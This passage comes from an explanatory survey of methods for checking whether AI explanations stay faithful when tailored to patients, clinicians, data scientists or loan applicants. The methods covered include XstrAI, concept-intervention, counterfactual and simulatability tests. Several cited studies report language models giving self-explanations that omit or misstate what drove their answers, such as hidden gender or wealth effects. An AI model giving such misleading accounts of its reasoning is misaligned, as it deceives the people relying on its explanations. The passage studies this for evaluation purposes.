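Here $n$ is the number of cases, $t_{k,a}$ is the text about case $k$ for audience $a$, $t_{k,\text{ref}}$ is the most technical version of the same case, and $m$ is any agreement score. Every audience gets the same cases, so one audience cannot score lower just because its cases were harder. A single average over all versions would hide the loss. If missing directions count as wrong, the three invented versions score 5, 5 and 2 out of 5, an average of 80%.

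Some scores need a different standard for each audience. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), practitioners who didn't know SHAP found the raw values unhelpful, and the developers removed them from the explanations. The practitioners also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". A program that required exact matches would count the rounded pressure as an error, so a checker should decide in advance how much rounding each audience's version may contain. Every version can be held to the same standard on whether a factor raised or lowered the output, because rounding a number or leaving it out doesn't change the direction.

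### Three versions of 208 medical predictions

Musicco and colleagues made this comparison with XstrAI, their system for explaining predictions to patients, clinicians and data scientists. They trained one random forest to predict diabetes and another to predict stroke, using public datasets of 768 and 5,110 people. They balanced each dataset so that half the people had the condition, which left 536 and 498 records, and set aside a fifth of each for testing. The diabetes model was right 68% of the time and the stroke model 77%, where guessing would give about 50%. This low accuracy matters little for the comparison, because explanations can be faithful to a weak model.

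XstrAI divides the writing among three language-model agents. The Framer reads the evidence record and plans the text for one audience, choosing the order of the factors, the tone and the necessary cautions. The Narrator writes the text from the record and the plan. The Reviewer checks the draft for invented facts, wrong directions or sizes, causal or diagnostic claims, medical advice, and language unsuited to the reader. It can send a draft back to either or both of the other agents, at most twice. The process ends after the third draft, even if the Reviewer still finds problems.

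In the stroke case described earlier, the draft for the patient presented two factors as reasons for a prediction they had worked against. The Reviewer scored this draft 2 out of 5, left the plan unchanged, and told the Narrator to separate the factors that pushed towards the prediction from those that pushed away from it. Musicco and colleagues don't report how many such errors the Reviewer caught or let through, so the example shows that it can catch a reversed direction but not how reliably.

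They compared XstrAI with 11 other configurations, built from five basic designs:

- One language model writes a single text for everyone.
- One language model writes for a particular audience, which the prompt describes (a role prompt).
- A second language model reviews a text for everyone and can ask for revisions.
- A rule-based program also checks that text, for instance for the presence of SHAP values.
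- Explingo, an earlier system, writes and reviews one very short text for everyone.

The role prompt is the most useful comparison for a bank because most people would try it first. Musicco and colleagues ran it with two language models, Qwen and Gemma. In XstrAI, Qwen writes and Gemma reviews.

The table gives the agreement scores, which are based on claims extracted by a language model. The reading grade estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs to understand each version.

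| Version | Sign agreement | Rank agreement | Value agreement | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 17.06 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 15.69 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.698 | 0.789 | 0.000 | 12.09 |
| Role prompt, patient (Qwen) | 0.992 | 0.961 | 0.782 | 12.79 |
| Role prompt, patient (Gemma) | 0.991 | 0.891 | 0.972 | 10.35 |

The entire loss in sign agreement occurs in the patient texts. Their value agreement is zero by design, because XstrAI keeps raw measurements out of them. XstrAI was not designed to remove directions, however, and the paper's conclusion describes "strong empirical alignment" with the evidence without mentioning that a third of the directions were missing or wrong in the patient texts.

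Simplification does not explain the loss. With Qwen, the role prompt used the same records and writing model as XstrAI, and its patient texts had the same average length (162 words) and almost the same reading grade, but it kept 99% of the directions. With Gemma, the role prompt's texts were shorter than XstrAI's and nearly two grades easier, and it again kept 99%. Something in XstrAI's additional planning, instructions or review must therefore have caused the loss. Musicco and colleagues have not yet tested the prompts separately, so the specific cause is unknown. One possible cause is the instruction to avoid alarming patients. A writer following it might change "your blood sugar raised the estimate" to "your blood sugar was one of the things the model looked at", which is less alarming but leaves out the direction.

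### What a sign agreement of 0.698 can show

Low sign agreement can mean that texts state wrong directions or that they state none. Suppose two letters both correctly say that debt, missed payments and a short credit history raised the applicant's risk. One adds, "We also looked at your income and savings." The other adds, "Your income and savings also counted against you." If missing directions count as wrong, both letters score 3 out of 5. But the first applicant doesn't learn how her income and savings affected her risk, while the second is led to believe, wrongly, that they raised it.

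Musicco and colleagues do not say how they score a missing direction, but their results suggest that it lowers the score. XstrAI's patient texts leave out measurements and get a value agreement of 0.000. If the scoring skipped missing values, there would be no score to report, and if it counted them as correct, the score would be 1, although the software might record an empty score as zero. The patient texts that Qwen wrote from a role prompt have reduced value agreement. Musicco and colleagues say this is because the prompt only partly suppressed the values, which makes sense only if omissions lower the score.

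Explingo's texts had a sign agreement of 0.999 when a language model extracted the claims but 0.075 when a rule-based program did. The program probably failed to find most of the directions and scored the missing ones as wrong, because otherwise it would have had to misread more than nine in ten of those it did find.

If omissions do count as errors, then

$$1 - 0.698 = 0.302 = w + u$$

where $w$ is the share of directions that the texts reverse and $u$ is the share that they leave unstated. Any split is possible. At one extreme, the patient texts reverse nothing and are merely vague about 30% of the factors. At the other, they tell patients the opposite of the truth about 30% of them. The Reviewer checks directions, which is some reason to expect more omissions than reversals, though a text can leave the system without its approval. If omissions did not count after all, the whole 30% would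 be reversals among the stated directions, and the result would be much worse.

The figure is an average over claims, so it doesn't show how many patients got a faulty text. It does show that the extractor recovered far fewer correct directions from XstrAI's patient texts than from its other versions or from patient texts written with a role prompt. Anyone who relied on XstrAI's patient texts would probably have the same difficulty.

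A stricter rule would remove the ambiguity by counting an unstated direction as a failure. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit in which every factor that an explanation cites must appear in the prose with its observed value and signed contribution. Every number in the prose must be traceable to the attribution, and the base value, the cited contributions and a remainder must add up to the stated estimate. The developers audit the texts used to train a small language model and repair any that fail.

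The rule is too strict for a refusal letter, which would have to include every number. A bank could apply the whole audit to the data scientist's version and require only the direction in the applicant's version. It should then report how many directions are correct, reversed or missing for each audience.

### Two extractors, one set of texts

Musicco and colleagues extracted the claims from every text twice, once with fixed rules and once with the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The rules identify the direction of a feature's effect from SHAP values and from phrases such as "raises" or "negative contribution".

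| Texts | Sign agreement, rules | Sign agreement, language model |
|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, clinician | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| XstrAI, data scientist | 0.892 | 1.000 |
| XstrAI, patient | 0.376 | 0.698 |
| Role prompt, patient (Qwen) | 0.337 | 0.992 |
| Role prompt, patient (Gemma) | 0.563 | 0.991 |
| Explingo, general | 0.075 | 0.999 |

The choice of extractor changes which system looks better. XstrAI's patient texts score slightly higher on faithfulness than those Qwen wrote from a role prompt when the extractor uses rules, but much lower when it uses a language model. The rules depend on technical vocabulary, which patient texts avoid, so all the patient versions score badly with them regardless of content. A bank that used rules to compare its audiences would find much lower faithfulness scores for applicants in almost any set of letters, including accurate ones.

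The language model may make the opposite error and fill in the direction that common sense suggests when a text gives none. Scores of exactly 1.000 don't rule this out. Musicco and colleagues don't report comparing either extractor with human labels. Such a comparison would be especially useful for the patient texts, where the two extractors disagree widely.

Rank agreement depends less on the extractor. For XstrAI's patients, it is 0.773 with rules and 0.789 with the language model, probably because both extractors can fall back on the order in which the factors appear.

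Running both extractors is still worthwhile, because the bank can then have a person read the passages where they disagree. In the invented case, a rule that looks for "lowered" might fail on "Your income and savings counted in your favour", and a person would immediately confirm the language model's reading. The rule might also fail on "Your income was considered", but a person would reject the language model's reading of that sentence, and someone would have to rewrite the letter.

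### Putting changeable factors first

XstrAI's lower rank agreement for patients is partly intended. Musicco and colleagues marked each factor as changeable, such as body mass index, or not changeable, such as age. They then measured how many places each factor moved from the SHAP ranking to the text, with a positive number meaning that it moved up.

| XstrAI version | Changeable factors | Other factors |
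|---|---|---|
| Clinician | +0.011 | −0.006 |
| Data scientist | +0.004 | +0.013 |
| Patient | +0.622 | −0.305 |

Only the patient texts put factors open to intervention ahead of strict SHAP order, although all three versions come from the same records. Musicco and colleagues defend this as a choice, because a patient wants to know what she can do. In their view, adaptation to an audience may "legitimately reshape explanation structure".

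The defence is reasonable for the order of the factors, if the text doesn't imply that the first factor weighed most. A sentence such as "We begin with the factors you may be able to change" would prevent that. But the defence doesn't apply to directions, because a text can put body mass index first and still say that it raised the estimate. The decision to reorder therefore explains some of the 0.789 for rank and none of the 0.698 for sign.

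Even an average move as small as 0.622 places may include large moves. For example, if one changeable factor in a text jumps from fifth place to first and five others stay where they were, the average is 0.67. A checker should therefore also report how often the factor with the largest attribution lost first place.

These results don't show whether language models move changeable factors up without being told to, because Musicco and colleagues report which factors moved only for XstrAI. The role-prompt texts for patients also departed from the SHAP order, with rank agreement of 0.891 and 0.961, but these figures don't show which factors moved up.

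### Adding detail until the formula can be recovered

A writer can also use the check while drafting, to decide how detailed a text has to be. In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) do this for symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula that fits a set of data. Because the formula is known, they can test an explanation by asking whether a reader could reconstruct the formula from it.

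One language model, the explainer, describes the formula at the lowest of five levels of detail. A second, the validator, reads the description and tries to reconstruct the formula. A program then feeds the same 200 inputs to both formulas and records the largest difference:

$$\delta(g, f) = \max_{x \in X} |g(x) - f(x)|$$

Here $f$ is the true formula, $g$ is the reconstructed one and $X$ is the set of test inputs. The explanation passes if the largest difference is at most 2% of the output's standard deviation. If not, the validator gets another attempt, and then the explainer writes a new description at the next level.

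| Level | What the explainer must describe |
|---|---|
| 0 | The overall trend |
| 1 | Each term and the direction of its effect |
| 2 | The relative size of the effects |
| 3 | Curved effects and interactions |
| 4 | The full formula, term by term |

The levels correspond roughly to the different explanations of the invented loan decision. The applicant's letter is at level 1. The loan officer's note, which identifies the factor that raised the estimate most, is at level 2. The data scientist's version is at level 3 because it mentions the interaction between debt, missed payments and credit history.

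Mayrhuber and colleagues ran ten searches for a formula on each of five datasets and made five attempts at explaining each result, for a total of 250 runs. A formula's length is the number of variables, constants and operations in it.

| Dataset | Length of formula | Explanations that passed | Median level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 9–13 | 80% | 1 |
| Friedman 1 (artificial) | 12–17 | 62% | 2 |
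| Friedman 2 (artificial) | 3 | 100% | 1 |
| Polynomial (artificial) | 7 | 88% | 2 |
| Trigonometric (artificial) | 5–17 | 90% | 1 |

Overall, 84% of runs passed, and 57% did so at level 0 or 1. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was weak (0.28). On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated explanations of the same formula than between formulas. Much of the result therefore depended on how the language models happened to write and read the explanations.

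The trigonometric formulas fitted their data badly and accounted for only 12% to 30% of the variation. Even so, 90% of their explanations passed.

Success at the low levels doesn't show that the information they require is enough to reconstruct a formula. At level 1, the explainer has to state only the terms and their directions. "Income lowers the risk" is true whether income has a small or a large weight, so no one could reconstruct the formula to within 2% from such a statement. Most of the diabetes formulas have weights of this kind, yet half of the successful explanations needed no more than level 1. The texts must often have included numbers that level 1 doesn't require, or else the validator got help. It did get help on its second attempt, when it received its own wrong formula and the size of the error, so a pass on that attempt doesn't show that the text alone was sufficient. Most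 of the passing runs needed only one attempt, though.

Llama 3 8B, a small language model, also filled both roles, and it may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a person would. Mayrhuber and colleagues did not test human readers. Their levels vary the amount of detail but not the audience, so the results cannot show whether a description written for laypeople would pass.

A bank could adapt the idea by having the validator recover the evidence record instead of the model's formula. From the applicant's letter, the validator would have to recover only which factors raised the risk and which lowered it. The bank would start with a one-sentence letter and add detail until the validator classified the factors correctly. From the data scientist's version, the validator would also have to recover the SHAP values.

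Recovering directions is much easier than recovering a formula, so a draft is more likely to pass by luck. A validator guessing at random would get all five directions right once in 32 attempts on average, and would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A validator that used common sense to guess would succeed more often. The bank should allow one attempt per draft, let the validator answer "not stated", and include cases with surprising attributions. Once a draft passes, a different extractor should check it, because the bank has in effect selected a text that suits the first extractor.

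### Why audience fit is no evidence of faithfulness

The faulty letter to the invented applicant is short, plain and addressed to her, and it would remain so if the bank corrected it to say that her income counted in her favour. Whether a text suits its audience depends on the text and the reader, and one can judge it without knowing anything about the model. A letter can therefore misstate the direction of a feature's effect and still suit its reader just as well.

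Musicco and colleagues measured how well the explanations fit their audiences in several ways. They first collected sentences from medical papers, machine learning papers and the public health site MedlinePlus to represent writing for clinicians, data scientists and patients. For each sentence of an explanation, a program found the ten most similar sentences in the collection and counted how many represented each audience. By this measure, XstrAI's patient texts resembled writing for patients 79% of the time for stroke and 99% for diabetes. The patient texts from role prompts did so between 1% and 27% of the time.

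The role-prompt texts, which looked least like writing for patients, kept 99% of the directions, while XstrAI's kept 70%. A text that closely resembles MedlinePlus articles may leave out more of the directions, because those articles explain illnesses in general and don't report how a factor affected one model's output.

Language models acting as judges gave a similar picture. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each saw XstrAI's three versions of a case in random order and had to match them with their audiences. All three were right every time, in all 208 cases. They then ranked the texts of all 14 systems (the 11 alternatives and XstrAI's three versions) for each audience. Musicco and colleagues turned the rankings into scores in which

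$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of system $i$, the average system scores zero, and $P$ is the estimated probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$. For patients, XstrAI came first with 6.27, which gives it an 84% chance of beating the runner-up, the role prompt with Qwen. It also came first for clinicians, with 2.60, and third for data scientists, behind both role prompts. The judges thus preferred the patient texts with a sign agreement of 0.698 to ones that scored 0.992. Musicco and colleagues mention no step in which the judges compared the texts with the record, so they may have had no means of noticing what was missing.

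People also liked the texts. Five clinicians, five data scientists and five laypeople standing in for patients each rated six explanations written for their group on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rating | Clinicians | Data scientists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Clarity | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Usefulness | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Trust | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

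The laypeople's 4.2 was for the statement that they understood the factors influencing the prediction. They were rating their own understanding, and nobody asked them in which direction any factor had influenced the prediction. Musicco and colleagues call the survey preliminary because it had so few participants and no texts from other systems for comparison.

Human readers are less reliable than the judges at identifying whom a text is for. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of plans that assign tasks to robots and people on a building site or a farm. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 72 explanations for AI experts, for experts in finance or administration, and for non-experts. Five academics with a background in computer science then tried to identify the intended reader. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared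 with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

| Intended reader | Identified correctly, building site | Identified correctly, farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0% | 90% |
| Finance or administration expert | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-expert | 36.7% | 23.3% |

By Vázquez and colleagues' own figures, the texts for AI experts were the easiest to recognise only in the farm setting, although the paper says this was true in both settings. The texts for non-experts were the hardest to recognise in both, and in the farm setting raters did worse on them than they would have by guessing. One reason may be that terms such as "Pareto optimality" appeared in texts for all audiences. The design also made the task harder because it combined each audience with every tone, format and level of detail, so some texts for non-experts were long and formal. The five raters included nobody from finance and no non-experts,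 although a third of the texts were meant for non-experts.

The difference from XstrAI's perfect score may be due to the texts, the raters or the task, since XstrAI's judges only had to sort three versions shown side by side. Neither result measures faithfulness. Vázquez and colleagues' raters could have correctly identified the intended reader of every text even if all 72 texts had described the wrong plan.

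Ratings of faithfulness seem to depend less on the reader than ratings of simplicity do. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing different kinds of reader. The role accounted for 71% of the variation in their ratings of simplicity, but only 7% for faithfulness. This is the result to hope for, since a statement about a model is equally true for a developer and a customer. But these ratings are opinions, and raters who agree can all be wrong. Lukassen and colleagues cite experiments by Shymanski and colleagues in which people found placebo explanations, which contain no real information, as satisfying as ones they could act on.

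Fit becomes a danger to faithfulness when a system learns from it. Vázquez and colleagues' system, COMPASS, chooses the tone, format and level of detail that a reader is most likely to accept. It estimates the acceptance rate of each option from past feedback and converts it into a reward:

$$r = \frac{\text{accepted} + 1}{\text{accepted} + \text{rejected} + 2}, \qquad \text{reward} = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}$$

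The factor $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the reader's estimated attention and understanding, 0.75 if it partly suits them, and 0.5 if it doesn't suit them at all. In a demonstration, AI experts accepted texts written in paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. After further feedback, the totals were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, which lowers the reward from 16.9 to 11.3 when $\kappa$ is 1. The system then switched to numbered lists.

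The reward does not depend on whether the explanation is true. This is fairly harmless when the system chooses between paragraphs and lists, but less so when it chooses the level of detail, which also determines what the text leaves out. If the invented bank tuned its letters this way, and applicants more often accepted letters that were vague about their income, the letters would become vaguer. The bank could prevent this by letting the system choose only among drafts that have already passed the check against the record.

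## Testing explanations that a language model gives of itself

Suppose the invented bank gives the applicant's file to a language model instead of its risk model. The language model recommends refusing the loan and adds, "She owes too much, has missed payments and earns too little." This self-explanation comes without SHAP values, so the bank has no evidence record to compare it with. The bank can still change the file, ask again, and see whether the new answers fit the stated reasons.

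Researchers have developed three kinds of test from this idea. In the first, they change one part of the input at a time and check whether the parts that affect the answer are the ones the explanation mentions. In the second, they ask the model for an edit to the input that would reverse its answer, then make the edit and see whether the answer reverses. In the third, they check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

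### Changing one concept at a time

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. The candidates were an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills or character in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, GPT-3.5 preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. If the explanations had been faithful, GPT-3.5 would still have preferred the younger candidate, now a man.

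To apply the idea to any question, Matton and colleagues divide the question into concepts, such as the candidates' ages or genders, because explanations usually refer to concepts and not to single words. They measure how much each concept affects the answer:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{KL}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the current value of concept $C$, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the same question with that value changed to $c'$. $P(Y \mid x)$ is how often the model gives each possible answer. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. The formula averages it over all the alternative values $\mathcal{C}'$. For the gender swap in the nurse example, it gives

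$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

They also measure how often the explanations for the original and altered questions give the concept as a reason for the answer. The explanations never give gender as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measures across all the concepts in a question. It is high if the explanations mention influential concepts often and unimportant ones rarely.

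A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, writes the altered questions and decides which concepts each explanation presents as reasons. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A statistical model then pools the results across questions, assuming that related concepts have effects of similar size.

The table gives the average scores for 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% intervals in brackets.

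| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, which are more than two years old. The results for individual questions are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the models are asked which man is generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. For GPT-4o, wealth had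 an effect of 0.64 but never appeared in the explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and always appeared in them. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models avoid judging people once their social identity is known, so the hidden reason in this case was probably caution and not prejudice.

The same question shows that a score can mean little. All three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so there was no difference between them for its explanations to reflect. Claude still scored 0.45, probably because the statistical model pulls each question's score towards the dataset average. A checker should look at the effects before the score.

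The test also doesn't show the direction of an effect, which matters for refusal letters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so it measures only how far the answers moved. If the invented applicant's income had counted in her favour, the statement that she "earns too little" would still pass, because it mentions a concept that had an effect. The bank would have to record separately whether changing her income made refusal more or less likely.

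### Asking for an edit that would reverse the answer

A self-explanation can also be a counterfactual, a statement of what would have led to a different answer. Suppose the explanation is that the language model would have recommended the loan if the applicant had owed half as much. The bank can halve the debt in the file and ask again in a new conversation. If the language model still recommends refusal, the explanation was false.

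*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model decided whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether one sentence followed from another. It then tried to reverse its answer with the smallest possible edit to the text, and classified the edited text. For instance, a model that had classified a review as negative might change "dull" to "engaging". The study measured faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of edits that changed the model's answer.

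| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Flip rate, film reviews | Flip rate, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1) | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 (70) | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 94% | 94% |

Across all the models, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

A high flip rate is limited evidence of self-knowledge, because a bad review can be rewritten as a good one without knowing how a particular model classifies reviews. The larger models may just be better at editing. A checker could test this by having another model write the edits. If those edits reversed the answer as often, the model under test would have shown no special knowledge of itself.

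An edit can also reverse the answer without identifying the original reason. The invented applicant might have got the loan with twice her income, even if her debts were the reason for the refusal. That information would be true and possibly useful to her, but it would not show that she was refused because of a low income.

The wording of the request also affects the edits. Kalyvas and colleagues tried three prompts, one of which had the model first list the words that had caused its answer and then edit only those. This prompt produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the edits closest to the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, also in 15 of 20. They conclude in their discussion that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but their results are mixed. Its flip rate was higher than the plain prompt's in 11 of the 20 combinations,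 but lower for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

### Predicting answers to similar questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure simulatability with language models in place of human readers. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question that differs slightly. It predicts the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

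$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with five language models as predictors. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most pairs are real cases that differ in one or two features, which avoids inventing people with impossible combinations of features.

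Every model's explanations raised accuracy. Gemma 3 4B's explanations raised it from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6. This normalised gain of 36.5% was the highest of any model. The lowest was 11.0%, for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B. GPT-5.2 had a normalised gain of 34.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had 28.4%, so beyond a modest size, larger models did not do consistently better.

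No explanation could have scored 100%, because the models' answers vary at random. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would score 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

The gain varied widely between subjects. It averaged 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

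Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The predictors may also have been wrong before reading the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

An explanation may also help for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The researchers therefore replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

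| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's emphasised several factors, including the low salary and junior post. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors predicted a model's answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

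Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Self-explanations had a consistent advantage, but another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain. One likely reason is that any argument for the original answer corrects a bias in the predictors. In cases where the answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected a different one 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. A bank that used this test should therefore compare each self-explanation with both another model's explanation and no explanation.

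### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP values

If the input is a table, a checker can compute SHAP values for a language model in the same way as for any other model. These values would give the invented bank the evidence record it lacks, but computing them requires many answers from the language model. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), explaining one case took about 440 answers, even with a method that reduced the number by sampling only four orderings of the 21 features.

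AlMarri and colleagues tested four open-weight models on predicting company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They also asked each model whether a given feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on the classification. They compared each reply with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values over 250 cases, treating correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Random guesses would agree with the SHAP result about 33% of the time.

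| Model | Agreement, effect only | Agreement, effect and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Asking for an explanation raised the average agreement of all four models, but two remained close to chance. The models disagreed with their SHAP values even about some of the most important features.

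The researchers asked the models about each feature in general, not about particular decisions, so these results do not show that the models gave false accounts of their decisions. A model might correctly state that high profits protect a company from bankruptcy and still use the profit figures badly. The models were also weak classifiers, and a single label per feature cannot describe an effect that changes direction, such as when both very low and very high values are harmful.

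AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations rely on what a feature's name suggests instead of how the models use the feature. This would resemble how the language models "corrected" surprising SHAP tables. The researchers propose replacing the names with neutral labels in the prompt, though this would also remove knowledge the model may need to classify the case.

The invented bank could not save money by explaining its language model with the SHAP values of a conventional model trained on the same data. AlMarri and colleagues compared the language models with LightGBM, a widely used model based on decision trees. On average, a feature's effect had the same direction in both models in only 55% to 60% of comparisons.

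### Do these tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Their argument concerns tests that alter the input, such as concept changes and counterfactual edits, and they leave simulatability aside. Such tests, they write, rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified:

- Two models give the same answers only if they reason in the same way.
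- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They argue that none of these holds for language models. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It can react to a change that means nothing to a person, such as a missing comma. It can also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models, for example, still predict a sentiment after all the words that express it are removed. Altered text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

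Some of the tests already partly account for randomness and unnatural inputs. Matton and colleagues collect 50 answers to each question, and Mayne and colleagues calculate how far randomness limits the score. Kalyvas and colleagues turn off random sampling, which makes answers repeatable but hides how close a decision was. Mayne and colleagues also avoid most unnatural inputs by using real cases.

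A checker can make meaningless changes to the input and measure how often the model's answers change. If reordering the lines in the invented applicants' files changed 10% of the recommendations, the bank could not conclude much from finding that a change to income altered 12% of them.

A model's reliance on stored knowledge is itself a finding. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation that gives certain words as the reason is unfaithful if removing them doesn't change the answer. But if the applicant's debts and missed payments were each enough for a refusal, removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, even though both were reasons. The bank would have to remove both at once to discover this. Matton and colleagues likewise suggest changing several concepts at once to deal with correlated concepts.

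The objections are good reasons to repeat tests and add controls, but Herrewijnen and colleagues' own proposal depends on keeping the tests. They want researchers to judge self-explanations by whether people can act on them, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### Explanations at four reading levels

None of these tests compares explanations written for different readers. Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) varied the reader in *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, but they did not measure faithfulness. They had four open-weight models check health claims, detect hate speech in two datasets, and judge how pairs of sentences were related. In each prompt, they also asked for a three-sentence explanation for a college, high school, middle school or sixth-grade student.

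The explanations became easier to read when the prompt named a younger student, but the differences were smaller than requested. Five people with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning read 200 explanations, 50 for each requested level. They identified the level correctly 23.7% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Each model classified the case again at every reading level, so the request could have affected the answer as well as the explanation. Accuracy changed little overall, with an exception in one of the hate speech datasets:

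| Model | Accuracy, college | Accuracy, sixth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65.8% | 61.8% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 77.3% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.6% | 55.6% |

Three of the four models lost between 4 and 5 points. For Mistral and Mixtral, missing data may explain the loss, because the researchers had to discard up to 70% of these models' answers on some datasets when the answers did not follow the required format. Llama 3 did not have this problem, but the researchers ran the experiment only once.

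Hsu and colleagues assume that the model decides in the same way whatever reading level the prompt requests. Testing that assumption would require counting how many individual answers change between reading levels, because accuracy can stay the same even when answers change. For example, if a model changed ten correct answers to wrong ones and ten wrong answers to correct ones, its accuracy would be the same.

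### The missing experiment

An experiment on whether tailoring makes self-explanations less faithful would combine these methods:

1. Ask the model each question many times without mentioning a reader, and record how often it gives each answer.
2. Change the concepts in each question, again without mentioning a reader, and record how far and in which direction the answers move.
3. Choose one answer to each question. In separate conversations that all begin with that answer, ask for a version for each reader.
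4. Run the three tests on every version.
5. Repeat the first step with the reader named in the question, and count how often the answer changes.

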